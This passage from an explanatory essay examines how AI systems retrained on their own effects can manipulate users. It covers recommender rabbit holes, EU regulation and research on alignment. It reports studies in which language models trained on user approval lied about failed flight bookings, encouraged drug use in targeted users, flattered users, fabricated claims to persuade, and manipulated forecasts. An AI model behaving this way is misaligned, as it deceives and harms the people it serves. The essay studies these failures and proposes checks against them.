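A company can block such a group, deliberately or not. The 2026 paper cites earlier evidence that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can weaken collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies this conflict between privacy and collective action. The company might also never train on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) therefore has users alter their inputs to a trained model, which works without retraining but leaves the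 model unchanged.

After the next retraining, members can submit matched résumés with and without the mark. If the results are the same, the action isn't working. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that a group's ability to adjust its tactics depends on whether it can measure its effect. The method is technically close to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model through its training data, and a competitor could use it too.

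### What EU law can reach

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators some influence over some of these systems. As Rijo explains in *Explaining systemic risk* (2026), Articles 34 and 35 require the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks that arise from how their services are built and used. Each company reports every year, and outside auditors review its safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest round of reports, which includes Meta, TikTok and AliExpress. The risks include illegal content, harm to children and threats to free expression.

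These rules can apply to a feedback loop between one recommender and its users. In November 2026, the European Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission is concerned about TikTok repeatedly recommending similar videos based on what a user watched before, including sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view, which isn't a final decision, is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. Isola expects consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds.

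Effects that no single company causes are much harder to address, because each company assesses its own service. If the two forecasters were platforms, each could honestly report that its own feedback was 0.6 and that the outcome would settle if it were the only platform. Both reports could pass an audit while the shared outcome diverged. A regulator would have to add the two influences to see the problem.

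The Act has some provisions that could help. Under Article 45, the Commission can invite several platforms to draw up a code of conduct when a serious risk concerns them all, but joining is voluntary. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A researcher could in principle combine data from several platforms, but Article 40 doesn't let researchers make companies run randomised trials together.

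Much of the software in this field also falls outside these rules. They don't cover a petrol station's pricing software, for example, and competition law usually depends on showing an agreement between companies, which independent retraining doesn't require. A regulator that relies on separate company reports should therefore also track the shared outcome, such as average prices or the variety of what people watch. If the shared outcome keeps getting worse while every company reports a low risk, the systems' effects on one another may be the cause.

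## What this means for aligning systems retrained on their own effects

A recommender can lead people down a rabbit hole even when the company's own records of what they watched look excellent, and those records are what the company would naturally check.

Suppose a video service offers comedies and documentaries, and a viewer clicks on 45% of each when shown equal numbers of both. Each time the service raises one kind's share by ten percentage points, the viewer's click rate eventually rises by five points for that kind and falls by five for the other. If comedies do slightly better one week, the service shows more of them, and repeated retraining raises their share until the service shows only comedies. The viewer then clicks on 70% of the videos. If an analyst runs a short experiment with a few documentaries, the viewer clicks on only 20% of them. The analyst would therefore conclude from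 both the log and the experiment that comedies are the right choice.

The service has improved by its own measures. The click rate has risen from 45% to 70%, and clicks are easier to predict, with the lowest possible average squared error down from 0.248 to 0.21. But nobody can tell from the records whether the viewer would rather have kept an interest in documentaries, because the records only describe the viewer after that interest faded.

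This argument is weaker if the model hardly changes people's tastes. If a ten-point change in exposure shifted the click rate by only half a point, showing the viewer only comedy would leave the rates at 47.5% and 42.5%, and the log would be a fair guide to the viewer's original tastes. A team therefore needs to estimate its performative power before deciding how far to trust its scores. Narrower tastes also aren't always a loss, since some people are glad to have discovered chess and given up everything else. A system can score well on its own data whether or not the narrowing is a loss.

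### When a learner gains by changing people

The service in this example narrows the viewer's tastes by accident. It follows only the part of the gradient that treats the data as fixed, so its training gives it no direct incentive to manipulate anyone. A learner that also accounts for its effect on the data could predict the narrowing and avoid it, but it could also exploit the narrowing to improve its own objective.

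Suppose comedies are more habit-forming. A viewer used to documentaries clicks on 55% of them and on 30% of comedies. After four weeks of nothing but comedies, they would click on 80% of comedies. A service that only retrains keeps showing documentaries, while one that plans ahead can accept a click rate 25 percentage points lower for four weeks to get one 25 points higher in every later week. Changing the viewer therefore increases total clicks if the service plans more than eight weeks ahead.

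*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners pick up the strategy of raising their scores by changing their own inputs or training data. A change caused by the learner's own behaviour is called auto-induced distributional shift. It can be good, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents crashes. But a learner may also use the shift to raise its score in a way its designers didn't intend. Designers often prevent this by training the learner only on immediate results, which leaves out the later benefit of causing the shift.

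Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners trained only on immediate reward would ignore the later benefits of their actions. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. Learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always declined to cooperate, as intended. They often cooperated, however, when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each training step still discouraged cooperation, but a learner that always cooperates earns 0.5 more per round than one that never does, so the replacement process kept the cooperators.

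Selection had this effect even when it was based on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection happens. A similar correlation caused Q-learning with no outer selection to fail in three of five runs.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, so some drift was built in, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Outer selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. They tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from a learner's actions went to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in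 the news simulation.

A company can create outer selection without noticing. If it trains ten versions of a recommender on immediate clicks and keeps the one with the most active users after a month, it is selecting for whatever those versions did to people over that month.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

Telling a learning system to satisfy people's preferences doesn't settle what it should do if it can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe in them. He rates the first such recommendation at −100 and each later one at 100. The total is positive by the third recommendation, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

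They compare eight possible rules for whose judgement to follow, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Rules out help in improving on them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
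| The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Only those at the next moment | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Those of every possible version of the person, all of whom must prefer the system to its absence | Often permits only inaction |

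The clickbait example also shows why a shorter planning horizon isn't a complete solution. A short horizon removes strategies that take time to work, such as the one with the comedies. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

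They doubt that any rule is right in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of how to do it. But an optimiser applies its rule far more relentlessly than a friend would.

### Language models trained on users' approval

The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second rule in the table, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on ratings from the users themselves. They collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a small Llama model's answers, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the updated model.

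Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harm when users rewarded it for doing so. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and told users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In the therapy conversations, harmful advice appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Even if it gave harmful answers to all of the 2%, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by only two percentage points.

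Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but removed little of that behaviour. In the booking task, using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

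Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real users would. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real users. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, a company that trained on these ratings without correction would reward some of the conversations with the most potential for harm.

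OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

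The checks before release failed. The offline tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it, as expected for a model trained to be liked. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test results were good. Since the update combined several changes, we can't tell from the account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

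Stored ratings can favour agreement, so a model can become sycophantic without a live feedback loop. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training on human preferences can strengthen this bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more than humans did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

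In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them directly for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a sceptical juror, training one model increased the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

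Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the model had honest ways to score well, but the reward didn't distinguish honest arguments from lies. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising a given invented claim as false, which suggests that some inventions were mistakes rather than deliberate deception. Training the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

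### Competition for an audience

Each of these experiments trained one model, but real companies also compete for users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) argues that competition for audiences pushes language models towards deception. In the study, models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between two versions of each, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

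The gains in these headline figures are percentage points above an even split in contests with the original model, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of the time. The first two pairs of figures also combine results from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had only a 5.7% rise in deception, and the election pair combines one model's figure for votes with another's for disinformation. The table reports each run's results together, using the training method in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

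| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the absolute changes are small, and disinformation fell in the last row. When El and Zou replaced the audience with one described only by age, income and similar facts, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The persuasive gains seem real, at least in sales, where human readers preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

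The experiment also provides little evidence about how several learners adapt to one another, because the audience never changed and no rival retrained in response. Models also learned to deceive in experiments without competitors, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from competition and how much from rewarding approval.

Competition adds a problem that a single learner doesn't have, because no one company can undo a change that many caused. Suppose the comedy viewer divides time equally among five services, and tastes depend on the total mix. All five show only comedies, and then one returns to an even split. The viewer's click rate for documentaries rises only from 20% to 25%, although it would reach 45% if all five changed. The service that changed gets clicks on 45% of its videos, while its rivals get 65%. Its managers would probably conclude that the change had failed. If users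 or investors then favour the services with more clicks, the market acts as an outer selection. Developers of language models face a similar problem if they remove a trait from their own model but keep training on text from others that still have it.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Competing on accuracy can also remove learners' reason to influence people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a manager who asks an AI system to predict the result of each available action and then picks the action with the best forecast. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the manager picks the first project, and the expected score is −0.69. The system can raise its expected score to −0.56 by claiming that the first project has only a 20% chance, because the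 manager then picks the second project, which is worse but easier to predict.

Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. Moving the manager to a more predictable project then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. The manager also uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If one predictor reports 20% for the first project when its true estimate is 50%, and the other reports 50%, the manager still picks the first project. The predictor that misreports has an expected score of −0.92, against −0.69 for the other, so it ends up with a net score of −0.22 (calculated before rounding).

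Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the manager takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, a model trained in the ordinary way learned to manipulate the choice, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, the results kept improving, and the method could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

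The proof assumes that both predictors have the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. Two copies of one model have the same information, but rival companies usually don't. The simulations still worked when the predictors' information differed. However, in a project report on Manifund, a research funding site, Hudson calls a general solution for private information unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If it includes restaurants but not dishes, a forecast can still influence what the manager orders.

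In principle, a video service could score two click predictors this way, so that neither would gain by making viewers more predictable. This wouldn't fix the recommender that chooses the videos, because it is rewarded for clicks. It also wouldn't stop the accidental narrowing in the first example, where no learner was optimizing for influence over anyone.

### Checks an alignment team could run

Before deployment, a team could start by testing its training method in simple environments like those of Krueger and colleagues, which can reveal whether a new layer of selection teaches a learner to invest in changing its data. Passing doesn't prove that a method is safe, since rotating the learners passed these tests but failed in the news simulation.

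Fixed reference data can show whether the model itself has drifted. The team collects a set of cases before deployment, has independent people decide which responses are right, and never trains on them. If a new version starts to praise a bad business plan that the old one criticised, the change can't be due to new users. But such a set covers only the problems somebody thought of, and it goes out of date. To catch the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, the set should include pairs of conversations that differ only in what they reveal about the user, and draw on the kinds of conversation used in training.

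The team can measure some outcomes outside the loop. A pleasing answer can't change whether a flight booking exists. For advice, the team could ask users weeks later whether they regret what they did. These answers arrive slowly, and a user whose values have changed may sincerely approve of the change, as Bob would. The measure also loses its independence if the company uses it to choose between models, because models that influence the answers will tend to be chosen. It is safer to use it as a check that can stop a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

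Measuring how the system has changed people requires a comparison group. A holdout population is a random group of users who get a simpler or unpersonalised version for months. This approximates a world without the system, which Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. As in an A/B test, the holdout version must not learn from other users' data.

The team needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. If the system shifts that outcome by 25 points for the most vulnerable 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else, the average moves by only half a point, and the team needs about 160,000 people in each group. It would need fewer if it can identify users who are likely to be vulnerable and analyze them separately.

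A holdout group also keeps using other companies' products. In the example with five services, suppose one service shows its holdout group an even mix while everyone else gets only comedies. The group's click rate for documentaries would be five points higher than other users', although the five services together have lowered that rate by 25 points. To measure the other 20 points, the other services would have to change what they show the same people.
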